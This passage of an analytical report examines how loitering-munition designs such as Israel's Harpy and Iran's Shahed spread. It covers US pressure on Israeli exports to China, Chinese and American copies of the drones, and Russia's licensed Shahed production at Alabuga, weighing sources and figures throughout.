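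Later practice suggests that the agreement works as an American veto on Israeli sales to China, whatever its wording. Evron reports that American approval took so long that some Israeli deals with Chinese customers fell through. Someone in the Israeli arms industry told Arie Egozi, who covered the agreement for Flight International, that the Americans "not only bent our arm, they broke it".

The Pentagon restored cooperation gradually, which let it keep some leverage until Israel had done what it promised. Defense Industry Daily's *Follow-Up* describes a series of steps before technology-sharing could resume in full, and The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap* reports that American officials were waiting for Israel to pass its export law.

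Israel changed its system in two steps. In 2006 the Defence Ministry took licensing away from SIBAT and gave it to a new Defence Export Control Directorate, so that the same officials no longer promoted exports and approved them. Parliament passed the Defence Export Control Law in 2007. According to Evron, it

- extends the range of activities that need a licence;
- allows officials to consider international arms-control norms as well as Israel's security;
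- gives the foreign and industry ministries a formal part in decisions;
- applies the limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement for missiles and long-range drones, although Israel belongs to neither.

The Defence Ministry still dominates because the new directorate is part of it. If the Foreign Ministry objects to a licence, the ministries negotiate or the case goes to a higher level.

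Israel restricts exports to China more than the law requires. Evron writes that, after two bruising disputes, Defence Ministry officials refused exports that the United States allowed. The usual example is the ban on Israeli companies supplying security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, although other Western companies supplied it. But Shichor reports that the United States had blocked Israeli defence firms from the Olympic tenders, so Israeli caution may not have been the only reason for the ban. As of 2018, Segev had found no public evidence that Israel had relaxed its policy on defence exports to China.

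### Did Israel become more careful with Harop?

Harop, the camera-equipped successor to Harpy, went on sale around the time of the dispute. DIMSE dates the first sale, to Turkey, to 2005. If the dispute had made Israel more cautious about selling loitering munitions in general, that should be evident in its choice of later customers.

Azerbaijan is the clearest evidence that Israel's 2007 export law did not stop sales to countries in conflict. Long after the law took effect, Israel delivered the Harops that Azerbaijan used against Armenia, even though the conflict between the two countries was unresolved. Officials could have given weight to that conflict under the law, but they also had strategic reasons to approve the sale. Evron cites a report that Israel's large arms deals with Azerbaijan were partly meant to let Israel operate against Iran from Azerbaijani territory.

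Egozi's sources said that India was on the list of countries for which Israel had to notify the United States of planned sales, but India still acquired the Harop. American objections to Israeli exports to India had already softened by 2003, when The Washington Times (2003) reported that the United States would accept the sale of the Phalcon to India while still barring its sale to China. But the United States continued to block the sale to India of the Arrow, an anti-missile system that Israel had developed with American money, on the grounds that it exceeded the MTCR's limits. American officials thus objected to some sales because of the buyer and to others because of the weapon, but only objections to the buyer seem to have affected Israel's exports of loitering munitions.

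Sales records do not include refused licences, so the directorate could have turned away buyers whose requests never became public. But judging by the known sales, Israel seems to have banned exports to one customer, under pressure from an ally, and sold fairly freely to others.

### What China lost and what it kept

China lost the datalink, the second sensor, at least seven kits and its Israeli supplier. According to Shichor, Israel had also reportedly sold Taiwan a newer model of Harpy with the improved technology. If that is right, China lost ground relative to Taiwan as well.

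The length of the setback is hard to measure. China had unveiled its own loitering munition by 2011, and *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition* (Dombe, 2017) reported the public debut of the ASN-301, a near-copy of Harpy, in 2017. Counting from 2005, China took between six and twelve years to show substitutes in public. The real delay could have been shorter, since armies often have weapons before they exhibit them, or longer, if the early Chinese designs lacked the features that IAI was going to add. The refusal also may not have caused the delay. In 2005, Shichor expected China to have advanced drones of this kind soon, if it did not already, and regarded its purchases from Israel as a quick fix.

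China kept most or all of the drones, which its engineers could study, and the operators Israel had trained. The original Harpy was also still useful without the upgrade. If a crew switches off its radar to avoid the drone, the radar can't guide missiles, so the drone still does part of its job. The Chinese stock may have deteriorated without Israeli parts, but none of the accounts describes its condition after 2005.

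Withholding upgrades therefore limits a buyer only in a narrow sense. It probably kept one batch of China's weapons from improving for some years, but China kept those weapons and could still make similar ones. It would have mattered even less to a buyer that intended to fire its drones soon after delivery. Support matters most to a customer that plans to store a weapon for a decade, has no other supplier and cannot make its own parts. By the early 2000s China planned to store its weapons that long, but it was gaining other suppliers and the ability to make its own parts.

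Kumaraswamy's *At What Cost Israel-China Ties?* (2006) argues that using the hold also hurt Israel's reputation as a reliable supplier, because other customers now had to ask whether a quarrel with the United States would end their supply too. Evron, writing seven years later, thinks this fear proved unfounded. Israel has remained one of the world's large arms exporters, which supports Evron's view.

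The damage to Israel's influence over China was probably greater. Evron writes that in the 1980s Israel persuaded China to stop transferring ballistic missiles to Arab countries, and in return ended its own arms sales to Taiwan. The arms trade had given Israel access to Chinese leaders and something to bargain with. Once that trade ended, Israel had no substantial way to influence what China did in the Middle East, just as China was becoming more involved there.

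## Copying a weapon from a specimen

The Harpys that China kept after 2005 gave its engineers specimens to take apart. Reverse engineering means working out how to make a product by studying a specimen, without the maker's help. Writers on drones often use the term for any weapon that looks like an older one, but a country can produce a lookalike in other ways. In licensed production the original maker supplies the designs, tools and training, as Iran did for Russia's Shahed factory. A designer can also imitate an idea seen only in photographs and work out every part alone, or invent a similar weapon without any contact with the earlier one.

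Governments can refuse a production licence and try to keep specimens out of a rival's hands, but they can hardly stop anyone from imitating a weapon that has been on the news. In AI, the closest equivalent to reverse engineering is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

### What an engineer can learn from a specimen

An engineer with an intact drone can measure its shape, see its internal layout, and list its parts, many of which carry a manufacturer's name. Wreckage can be nearly as useful. Washington Examiner's *US displays Iranian drone found in Ukraine in push for international investigation* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) pieced together four Shahed-131s, smaller relatives of the Shahed-136, from debris found in Ukraine and exhibited them beside a nearly complete one from Iraq. DIA's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine*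 (2023) uses such comparisons to argue that drones from Ukraine and the Middle East had the same Iranian origin.

Much of the maker's knowledge is missing from the specimen. The software is stored on chips in a form that is hard for people to read, and the maker may have locked it. Without the maker's test records, the copier can't tell which earlier versions failed or why. Measuring a part gives one value, but the maker's drawings also show how far that value can vary before the part stops working. A finished drone also reveals little about how to build thousands cheaply. Copiers have to rediscover all this or use substitutes, and some substitute a great deal.

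### China's ASN-301

The ASN-301 is a Chinese anti-radar drone with a triangular wing and a propeller at the back, like Harpy. According to Dombe's report of its debut, the defence publisher Janes saw a mock-up at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2017 and judged that it seemed to be a near-copy of Harpy. The Chinese exporter listed its weight as 135 kg, the same as Harpy's, and both weapons launch from containers on a truck.

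The other published figures are less helpful. Dombe's report lists the ASN-301 as slightly shorter than Harpy, with a range of 288 km against Harpy's 500 km. But Gettinger's database gives a smaller length for Harpy, which would make the ASN-301 longer. The two ranges may also measure different things. The exporter claimed that the ASN-301 could fly for four hours and had a top speed of 220 km/h. At half that speed, it would cover 440 km, so the 288 km may be how far from the launcher it can operate.

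The Chinese weapon's age is uncertain too. Gettinger's database dates its unveiling to 2011, based on a US Army online catalogue, while Janes treated 2017 as the first showing. China received its Harpys in 1998–99, so the weapon appeared publicly 12 or 13 years later by the first date and 18 or 19 years later by the second. The 2011 date also determines when China enters the tally of designing countries. Without it, China's first dated entry would be the CH-901, a much smaller drone, from 2013.

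China may have had a working weapon well before it exhibited one. Dombe notes that pictures of similar launch trucks had appeared on Chinese websites by 2017, and the trade magazine ADT (2023) wrote that Chinese forces already fielded a "facsimile of the Harpy". Mandal's *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise* is more cautious. It describes state television footage of the Eastern Theater Command, whose area includes Taiwan, firing drones from a six-container truck, and takes the footage as a sign that the weapon could enter service soon. Army Recognition's *China tests ASN-301 anti-radar drone raising new threats*, about a 2025 test, describes a weapon that has gone from display model to field-ready.

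The television report did not name the drone in the footage. Mandal linked it to the ASN-301 because the two look alike, and thought it might be an updated version. The usual account, in which China bought Harpy, copied it and now fires the copy, therefore relies on appearance to link both Harpy to the ASN-301 and the ASN-301 to the drone in the footage.

There is some evidence of copying besides appearance. China had specimens and trained operators, and losing its supplier gave it a motive, so it most likely copied the Harpy in some way. It is much less clear what its engineers copied. The Harpy's most important part is its seeker, the receiver and software that find a radar and steer the drone into it, and no photograph shows whether the Chinese seeker uses anything from the Israeli design.

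### The American LUCAS

The evidence for the American copy is far better, because American officials boast about the copying. LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone built by SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) quotes US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, calling the drones "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones". TWZ's *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As Indispensable By U.S. Admiral* quotes Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, saying, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America."

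According to Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy* (2026), LUCAS began as a practice target for air-defence crews. The Pentagon gave SpektreWorks a captured Shahed to study, and the company built a target drone called the FLM 136. The Pentagon then decided to buy an armed version. It showed LUCAS publicly in July 2025 and announced the first unit to operate it that December. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the drone was first used in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran. A Central Command spokesman said each one usually costs about $35,000, according to NextGen Defense.

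LUCAS nevertheless resembles the Shahed-136 less closely than the ASN-301 resembles Harpy. Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, lists the FLM 136 at 81.5 kg and thinks LUCAS is probably similar. The Shahed-136 weighs 200 kg, according to *Shahed-131 and 136*, a profile by the American think tank CSIS, and it flies considerably further. Some LUCAS drones also have a camera and a satellite link, which the basic Shahed lacks. SpektreWorks seems to have copied the Shahed's layout and the idea of a very cheap drone, but designed a smaller aircraft with different electronics.

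Accounts differ on which Shahed SpektreWorks studied. Techtime says the company received one captured in the Middle East, and EurAsian Times cites a US defence official who said in late 2025 that the capture took place "a few years ago". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024 who pushed for the programme, said in an interview for *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon* (Altman, 2026) that the United States first obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in "essentially" early 2024. But the DIA was already exhibiting debris from Ukraine in August 2023, so Horowitz may have had a more complete drone in mind. He never worked with SpektreWorks, so its specimen could well have been a different one.

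The United States had a specimen to study long before 2024. The nearly complete Shahed-131 in the DIA's exhibition was recovered in Karbala, Iraq, in July 2021. The idea of building an American version reached Horowitz almost three years later, in May 2024.

Horowitz blames the wait on money rather than engineering, saying that nobody called the idea terrible but nobody had budgeted for it. His office had to make the case to the Pentagon's research officials, its innovation unit, the armed services and finally Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, who agreed that the risk was worth taking for what he remembers as only tens of millions of dollars. He traces the reluctance to a habit formed after the Cold War, when the American military bought small numbers of the best weapons available and saw little point in large numbers of "second-best" ones.

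Horowitz is not a neutral witness, since he promoted the programme and his account fits his own theory about how hard it is for armed forces to reorganise. But the dates support his account. A drone appeared in public 14 months after the proposal reached his desk, and one was used in combat after 21 months. Altman also cites a Wall Street Journal report that LUCAS was only a mock-up when the Pentagon chose it over more mature systems. If that is right, American companies could already build drones of this kind without a Shahed to copy. The specimen may have helped mainly by persuading buyers, since Iran had already shown that a cheap drone with modest abilities was worth having.

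Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) instead described LUCAS as a tacit admission that the American defence sector had lagged in cheap technology. The two diagnoses overlap, because companies had little reason to develop cheap drones that the Pentagon was not buying.

Building LUCAS in quantity is a separate job from copying the Shahed. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in fiscal year 2025, enough for about 850 drones at $35,000 each if all the money went to drones. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that a second company, Machina, has a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build the drones at remote locations. The government owns the design, so it can give it to several manufacturers, as Horowitz recommends. A second manufacturer doesn't have to take a Shahed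 apart, but it still has to learn how to make the drone.

### Why China took so much longer

| | ASN-301 | LUCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens | New Harpys, 1998–99 | Captured Shaheds, 2021 or early 2024 |
| First public display | 2011 or 2017 | July 2025 |
| Time from specimen to display | 12–19 years | About 18 months, or 4 years from 2021 |
| How the original finds its target | Radar seeker | Fixed coordinates |
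| Evidence of copying | Resemblance, possession of specimens | Officials' statements |

China's aerospace industry in 1999 was far behind America's in 2024, which must explain part of why the Americans copied faster. It can't explain all of the difference, because Iran developed the Shahed under sanctions and with a much smaller industry than China's, and the American copier was a small company, not a large arms manufacturer.

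The parts a copier had to reproduce probably mattered more. Harpy depends on a seeker, which the basic Shahed lacks. A German project from the 1980s suggests how hard a seeker is to make. The aircraft maker Dornier worked on an anti-radar drone called DAR, but its developers never produced a workable seeker, according to the naval commentator CDR Salamander in *Bollocks to the Iranian Engineers*. A seeker also needs data about the radars it is meant to attack, and a Harpy delivered in 1999 would hold, at most, the data its supplier had loaded. China was still trying to get an improved Harpy from Israel in 2003–04, so its engineers either could not yet make an equivalent or found it easier to buy one.

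A Shahed copier can also buy parts on the same market as Iran. The missile specialist Uzi Rubin, in RUSI's *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs*, describes the drone's electronics as largely commercial goods traded freely around the world. A DIA official made a similar point in C4ISRNET's *How Iranian drones found in Iraq, Ukraine reflect its growing ambitions* (2023). Harpy used expensive military-grade components, according to Techtime, so a Chinese copier would have had to develop equivalents or find a willing supplier.

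The interval between getting a specimen and showing a copy also depends on when a government wants to buy a copy. China had little reason to make its own weapon before it lost its supplier in 2005, and its interval falls to between 6 and 12 years if counted from then. The American interval falls to 14 months if counted from the proposal of May 2024. Both countries probably spent a good part of the full interval not working on a copy.

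The remaining intervals differ by a factor of five to ten. Differences in the seeker and the parts seem the best explanation, though China does not have to exhibit its weapons as soon as they are ready, while the Pentagon was eager to show off LUCAS. Two cases that differ in so many ways can't establish how much each factor contributed, but they suggest that withholding specimens delays copying for longer when the weapon depends on a component that is hard to copy. For a drone made of commercial parts that flies to fixed coordinates, the delay may be very short.

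### The family of triangular drones

LUCAS is based on the Shahed, but the Shahed's own origins are disputed. Writers have linked it to several older drones with a triangular (delta) wing and a rear propeller, including Dornier's DAR, the Harpy, and the Lark, made by the South African company Kentron. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, an anti-radar drone, is often included in the same lineage.

| Claimed descent | Best evidence for it | Strength |
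|---|---|---|
| DAR to Harpy | IISS traces Harpy to a German anti-radar drone | Fairly good |
| Lark to Harpy | A blogger's assertion | Weak |
| Harpy to ASN-301 | China owned Harpys; close match in role, weight and shape | Fairly good |
| Harpy to Shahed-131 | IISS, repeated by CSIS | Unsettled |
| Harpy to Chien Hsiang | Close match in role and shape | Unsettled |
| Shahed-136 to LUCAS | Statements by American officials | Very good |

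Sources date Harpy's introduction to between 1986 and 1991, which conflicts with the popular version of the German story. CDR Salamander writes that details of the German DAR design went to Israel after the project ended in 1994. An earlier transfer, while the project was still running, would fit IISS's account, and would mean that Israel got the design from its developers rather than by reverse engineering. AXILLARY was probably another influence, so Harpy could easily be based on more than one earlier design.

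The South African claim comes from Bayou Renaissance Man (2026), a personal blog, which says that Israel bought Kentron's design for "a relative pittance" and used it together with the German one. Israel and South Africa cooperated on arms in that period, so a sale is possible. But the database has the Lark appearing in 1991, after Harpy. Although Kentron could have been working on it in secret for years, a blogger's confident claim is weak evidence of a sale.

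CSIS states as fact that the Shahed-131 was a copy of the Harpy with satellite navigation added. It cites IISS for this, so the two institutes amount to one source. KKrVA's *Who Copied Who*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, calls the Shahed-136 an original Iranian design. Rubin considers the origins "quite obscure" and points to a delta-wing drone called Touphan that an Iranian news agency pictured in December 2014. It closely resembled the drones that struck Saudi oil installations in September 2019, which turned out to be Shahed-131s.

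Iran would have needed a Harpy to reverse-engineer it. Techtime suggests that Iran could have got the knowledge through China, with which it has close military ties, or from drones lost in Azerbaijan's fighting with Armenia. The Azerbaijani route looks wrong because Azerbaijan is recorded as having bought Harop, which has a different wing layout, and its forces reportedly first used it in 2016, more than a year after the Touphan picture. The Chinese route is possible, but the only evidence for it is that China had Harpys and was on good terms with Iran.

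It is also unclear why Iran would have needed a specimen to build a drone without a radar seeker. Techtime notes that the features the drone shares with Harpy, such as the wing, rear propeller and container launch, can be replicated without reverse engineering. All of these are visible in photographs, so Iranian engineers may have taken only the idea from Harpy, if they took anything.

When Taiwan's Chien Hsiang went on show in 2017, an official of the state institute that made it would not comment on whether Harpy had influenced the design or whether IAI had helped, according to Shephard Media's *NCSIST displays new loitering munition*. *TADTE 2019* (Wong, 2019) calls the drone indigenous but describes its airframe as comparable to Harpy's, including a pair of retractable panels in each wing. The panels are better evidence of a link to Harpy than a similar outline would be, because fewer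 designers would arrive at them by chance. But they don't show whether Taiwan copied Harpy or IAI helped to design the drone, and both are possible given Shichor's report that Israel had sold Taiwan a newer Harpy.

Outline alone is very poor evidence. Gettinger's database contains 17 delta-wing designs from 11 countries, from a Dornier drone of 1977 to a Turkish one of 2023 that weighs 7 kg. A triangular wing is compact and needs no separate tail, which is convenient for anyone who wants to pack several drones on one truck, so different designers can reach it by themselves. Eight of the 11 countries, France and Russia among them, are neither Israel nor buyers of Harpy in SIPRI's register, though there are unconfirmed reports of sales to two of the eight, Germany and Taiwan. Conversely, India and South Korea did buy Harpy, and none of the 22 designs that the database lists for them has a delta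 wing. (Most of these are smaller drones for other jobs, so this does not show that nobody in those countries studied Harpy.)

Judging by shape can even get the order of events wrong. The ASN-301 was on display in 2017, two years before anyone outside Iran is known to have examined a Shahed, yet Army Recognition lists the Shahed among the ASN-301's inspirations.

Wreckage is much better evidence. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 and later built lookalikes. KKrVA recounts that when Israel shot one down in February 2018, the Israeli air force confirmed that the wreckage had hallmarks of the American aircraft. The plentiful Shahed debris also shows that Iran reverse-engineered at least one part, the Shahed-131's rotary engine, which is a copy of a British model. The British manufacturer belongs to Elbit, the Israeli firm that Techtime names as the maker of Harpy's engine.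 The engine connects the Shahed to Harpy more closely than the wing does, but not conclusively. Rubin notes that modelmakers and drone manufacturers all over the world use the British engine, so Iran could have bought one without ever having seen a Harpy.

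## Licensed production and the transfer of know-how

SpektreWorks built its LUCAS drone without help from Iran. Russia wanted the same kind of drone sooner and in far larger numbers, so it chose licensed production and paid Iran for training as well as designs.

The training is meant to pass on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced mechanic, for example, can often hear that an engine is faulty without being able to explain exactly how. Many scholars of technology argue that designs alone do not transfer a capability because they leave this knowledge out. In a classic example from the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working one.

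If building weapons, like building lasers, depends on know-how passed on in person, governments should worry more about visiting engineers than stolen blueprints. The Shahed deal is a useful test of this because Russia bought both the designs and the training, and documents from the Iranian and Russian companies have become public.

### The deal and the leaks

In February 2024 a hacking group called Prana Network published 10 gigabytes of data from Sahara Thunder, a Tehran company that acted as a middleman for Iran's defence ministry. C4ADS's *Airborne Axis*, a 2025 study by an American research organisation, reconstructs the deal from these files. The buyer was Alabuga JSC, a company owned by the regional government of Tatarstan, which manages an industrial zone about 1,000 km east of Moscow. In November 2022 Sahara Thunder agreed to supply

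- 6,000 drone kits;
- blueprints, production technology and source code, the readable form of the drone's software;
- 300,000 hours of training in Iran and another 300,000 hours at Alabuga.

Alabuga would do at least 90 percent of production locally, making 2,400 drones a year and reaching a total of 6,000 within two and a half years. The price was 108.5 billion roubles, or about $1.75 billion. Apart from the kits, Iran was selling almost exactly what a manufacturer cannot learn by copying a sample drone.

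Alabuga paid partly in gold. A form from March 2023 records about 1.8 tonnes, worth $104 million. A contract from April refers to about 2.1 tonnes, which may have replaced the March delivery or added to it. If Russia delivered both, gold covered about 13 percent of the price.

C4ADS does not vouch for the accuracy of the files and could not establish who was behind the hack, but a separate leak supports them. In August 2023 The Washington Post published documents from someone inside Alabuga who opposed the war. Like the hacked files, they describe a plan for 6,000 drones. They put the project's cost at 151 billion roubles, with more than half going to Iran. Sahara Thunder's price would be 72 percent of that total. A team led by David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, thought the Post's documents appeared authentic.

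The agreement between the leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Post's report came out six months before the hack and a forger could have read it. Other evidence does not have this problem. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) had already noted a Wall Street Journal report of a 6,000-drone deal, in which an Iranian delegation visited an "empty site" in January 2023. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, used satellite images to track that site's growth from two unfinished buildings to as many as 116. C4ADS also matched flight records to the delegations' visits. The existence and rough size of the deal are therefore well established, but the training hours and the kit price are known only from the hacked files.

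### What the money bought

The contract price was about $292,000 for each of the 6,000 drones. The price quoted in the agreement for an order of that size was $193,000 per kit, or $1.16 billion for all the kits. That leaves about $590 million, a third of the total, for everything else.

Up to a third of the price may therefore have paid for know-how. This estimate could be too high, because some of that money bought equipment. It could also be too low, because the kit price probably already included some training, licences and infrastructure, according to C4ADS.

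It is also unclear what Iran meant by a kit. The Post described a plan with three stages, and Bermudez and colleagues give the numbers for each. Iran would supply about 600 drones, Alabuga would build the airframes for another 1,300, and for the last 4,000 or so Alabuga would make both the airframes and the main components. If Russia paid the kit price for all 6,000, much of that price was in effect a licence fee.

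Iran has said that each drone costs $30,000 to $50,000 to make. At that rate, even 6,000 complete drones would have cost Iran at most $300 million, or 17 percent of what it charged Russia. Iran's figure may be too low, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Russia mostly paid for machinery, know-how and the profit of a seller with few competitors.

The training was a small part of the contract price. The 600,000 hours equal 300 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, half in each country. Even at a generous $100 an hour, the training would have cost $60 million, about 3 percent of the contract. Alabuga planned to employ 810 people on each of three shifts, so the training averaged about 250 hours, or six weeks, per worker.

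The Post reports that about 200 employees and 100 students had trained in Iran by the end of spring 2023. If they had used all 300,000 hours set aside for Iran, each would have spent about six months there. They probably used much less, since the agreement dated only from November.

### From assembly to manufacture

Russia calls the Shahed-136 the Geran-2, and its production series carry different letters. Drones marked M, which C4ADS considers almost exact copies of Iran's own model, appeared in Ukraine first, and the earliest known one was shot down in September 2022. A series marked Ы, with minor internal changes, appeared several months later. A third, marked K, differs most from the original.

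Other evidence, unlike the letters, shows where a part came from. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined two drones downed in July 2023, eight months after the agreement, and concluded that Russia had begun to produce its own version. *The Pendulum Swings Back* (Lamson and Notte, 2025) reports that from that autumn Ukraine found more and more Russian-made components in the wreckage. But Chinese companies also replaced Iranian ones, and newer Gerans have a Chinese engine instead of the Iranian one.

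*Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones*, by CNN's Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues, reports that by August 2025 analysts and intelligence officials believed 90 percent of production stages took place in Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* cites the research group Frontelligence Insight, which thinks Russia merely assembles many of its "domestic" drones, largely from Chinese parts. Both could be right, since a factory can carry out most of the stages with imported parts. The drones also still depend on foreign chips. By either account, Russia needs Iran much less than it did in 2022.

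### Output, cost and staff

Most estimates of output since 2023 come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in persuading allies that the threat is large. Il Post's *La fabbrica di droni russa che sta cambiando la guerra* (2026) and NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* both rely on this source. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that counts the drones Russia launches, provides a partial check.

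| Date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 200 a month | Planned output | C4ADS |
| August 2023 | 300 in total, at most | Airframes made at Alabuga | The Washington Post |
| August 2025 | Over 5,500 a month | Output of Alabuga | Cotovio and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 3,000 a month | Output of Alabuga | Il Post |
| October 2026 | 10,000 a month | All Russian long-range drones, with decoys | NV |
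| November 2026 | 6,421 | Drones launched at Ukraine that month | Owl Insight |
| 2022 | $200,000 | Average price Russia paid per drone | Cotovio and colleagues |
| 2025 | $70,000 | Cost per drone | Cotovio and colleagues |
| 2023 | 2,430 | Planned staff | The Washington Post |
| February 2026 | About 20,000 | Workers the finished housing could hold | Bermudez and colleagues |
| September 2026 | At least 12,000 | North Korean workers, according to Russian media | Il Post |

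Il Post contrasts the figure of 3,000 a month with the 5,500 given by Bermudez and colleagues. However, Bermudez and colleagues were repeating other people's reports, and they note that satellite images cannot confirm production rates. Their number is probably the one Cotovio and colleagues got from Ukrainian intelligence in 2025. The lower figure might reflect a narrower count or a real fall in production.

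Another leak partly supports the lower figure. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on documents from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could provide 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 percent by 2029. If both numbers describe the same increase, Russia now makes about 36,000 such drones a year, or 3,000 a month.

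NV's total of 10,000 a month includes unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones. Only about 6,000 are identified as strike drones, of which 4,000 have jet engines and 2,000 are ordinary Geran-2s. Other estimates of jet production are lower. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000 a month, and the outlet's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* gives 3,000. Owl Insight's count implies that Russia launched about 2,800 jets in November, so if it was making only 2,000 a month, it would have been using up its stock.

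The contract planned for 6,000 drones in two and a half years. Alabuga completed them about a year early, according to Cotovio and colleagues, and even at 3,000 drones a month it makes that many in two months.

The drop from $200,000 to $70,000 is partly due to the 2022 price including Iran's profit, while the 2025 figure is apparently Russia's own cost. Still, the difference is what matters to a buyer. If Russia saves $130,000 on each drone, it recovers the whole $1.75 billion after about 13,500 drones, or less than five months of output at 3,000 a month, not counting the cost of the buildings.

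The staffing figures are the least well supported. In November 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian plan to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans at roughly $2.50 an hour. Il Post reported that at least 12,000 were already there, but since the number is the same, it may have mistaken the plan for something that had already happened. Bermudez and colleagues say the extent of North Korean involvement is unknown. There is better evidence that Alabuga recruits students, young women and workers from Africa, some of whom told AP that recruiters had tricked them into making drones.

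### How Iran lost its hold

Iran had the stronger position at first. Russia had few other sellers, and the Post's source says Iran used this to make Alabuga take smaller Shahed-131s it didn't want, many of them broken. Russia also still needed Iranian engines and electronics.

Iran's advantage shrank as Alabuga learned to make some parts and bought others from China. Iran had sold Russia the source code and the production line, so Russia could make its own upgrades, including larger warheads, whereas Israel had been able to withhold China's Harpy upgrade. Lamson and Notte concluded in September 2025 that Russia's reliance on Iran had passed its peak.

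They made a possible exception for the jet-powered Shahed-238, which Russia produces as the Geran-3 and might still want Iranian help with. That exception now looks smaller, since Il Post describes the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 as Russian products, and Ukrainian engineers who took apart a Geran-4 found a Chinese jet engine. Russia seems to have replaced much of its dependence on Iran with dependence on China.

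A Western intelligence official told Cotovio and colleagues that Iran had at first welcomed local production but that Russia's upgrades surprised it. The official described "a gradual loss of control for Iran over the final product" and said Iranian companies, including Sahara Thunder, had complained of unpaid bills. CNN could not verify the complaints, and Western governments have an interest in publicising a rift. Ali Akbar Dareini, an analyst at the Iranian president's research centre, called the relationship both cooperation and competition, and pointed out that Iran had not given its technology away for free.

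Iran got benefits besides money. C4ADS notes that the two countries' shared production methods make it easy for Russia to adopt Iranian improvements. Iran should be able to adopt Russian ones as easily. The war has also shown Iran which tactics get its drones past Western air defences.

### Onward transfer to Iran and North Korea

Russia may already have sent improved drones back to Iran. In March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, the Financial Times article *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says* (Judah, Foy et al., 2026) reported that Russia was close to completing a shipment. The New York Times had a similar account from two senior European officials, according to Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026). Officials told AP that the shipment included upgraded versions of the Shahed.

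None of the officials AP interviewed knew how many drones were involved. One European official's government could not confirm any transfer and thought a delivery by truck would be small and perhaps symbolic. The Kremlin called the reports false. The newspapers may also have relied on the same intelligence, so the three reports may not be independent.

The claim that Russia is sending drones to Iran has a little independent support. RUSI's *Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says* (2026) quotes Antonio Giustozzi, a researcher who had heard from inside Iran's Revolutionary Guards that the two countries were discussing drones. "They don't need more drones. They need better drones," he said of the Iranians. By May, Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* described the re-export of improved Gerans to Iran as under way. It is fairly safe to believe that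 the talks took place, and a small delivery seems likely. Even a few drones could help Iran, because its engineers could study and copy Russia's changes.

The evidence on North Korea concerns people rather than drones or designs. Bermudez and colleagues think it more likely than not that North Korean designers and engineers have at least visited Alabuga, but they base this judgement on how close the two countries have become, and nobody has reported seeing them there. North Korean workers could matter more than these visitors. If 12,000 of them really work 12-hour shifts, they work as many hours in just over four days as Iran sold to Russia in the whole contract. But they would mostly learn assembly, and little about how to design an engine or write the software.

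### Did Russia need the training?

The main evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge is what Alabuga's engineers could not do at the start. They sent Iran more than 120 questions. About a quarter of the drones shipped to them arrived damaged, and the team had neither the skill nor the spare parts to repair them. They considered the engine their hardest task, and later wrote a detailed description of it using information from specialists at its Iranian maker.

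But many of the early problems had little to do with tacit knowledge. In February 2023 managers warned of a 37-day delay, which they blamed on the Russian defence ministry's bureaucracy and on technical documents that Iran had failed to send. The engineers thought they could work out the missing written information themselves by reverse-engineering a drone that the ministry already had, but their managers refused because asking for one would make Alabuga look weak. The first request for the engine was similarly for two examples, one of them to take apart.

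The Post's documents show that the engineers were replacing unreliable parts early on and planning to manufacture on a larger scale than Iran had, with better quality control. Albright's team saw the shortage of skilled staff as a serious weakness and judged in August 2023 that Alabuga was unlikely to make 6,000 drones on time. The factory finished them ahead of schedule, so the shortage was less of an obstacle than the team had expected.

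LUCAS is the closest comparison. SpektreWorks had a sample of the Iranian drone but no Iranian help, and LUCAS was in combat 21 months after the proposal reached the Pentagon official who championed it. Russia had its own version eight months after its agreement with Iran. The gap of about a year overstates the time Iranian help saved, because the Americans spent part of their 21 months looking for funding and the early Russian drones still used Iranian engines and electronics. The gap may understate how much Iran helped with mass production, since the Pentagon's first contract covered only about 850 drones, while Russia's Alabuga plant built 6,000 in under two years.

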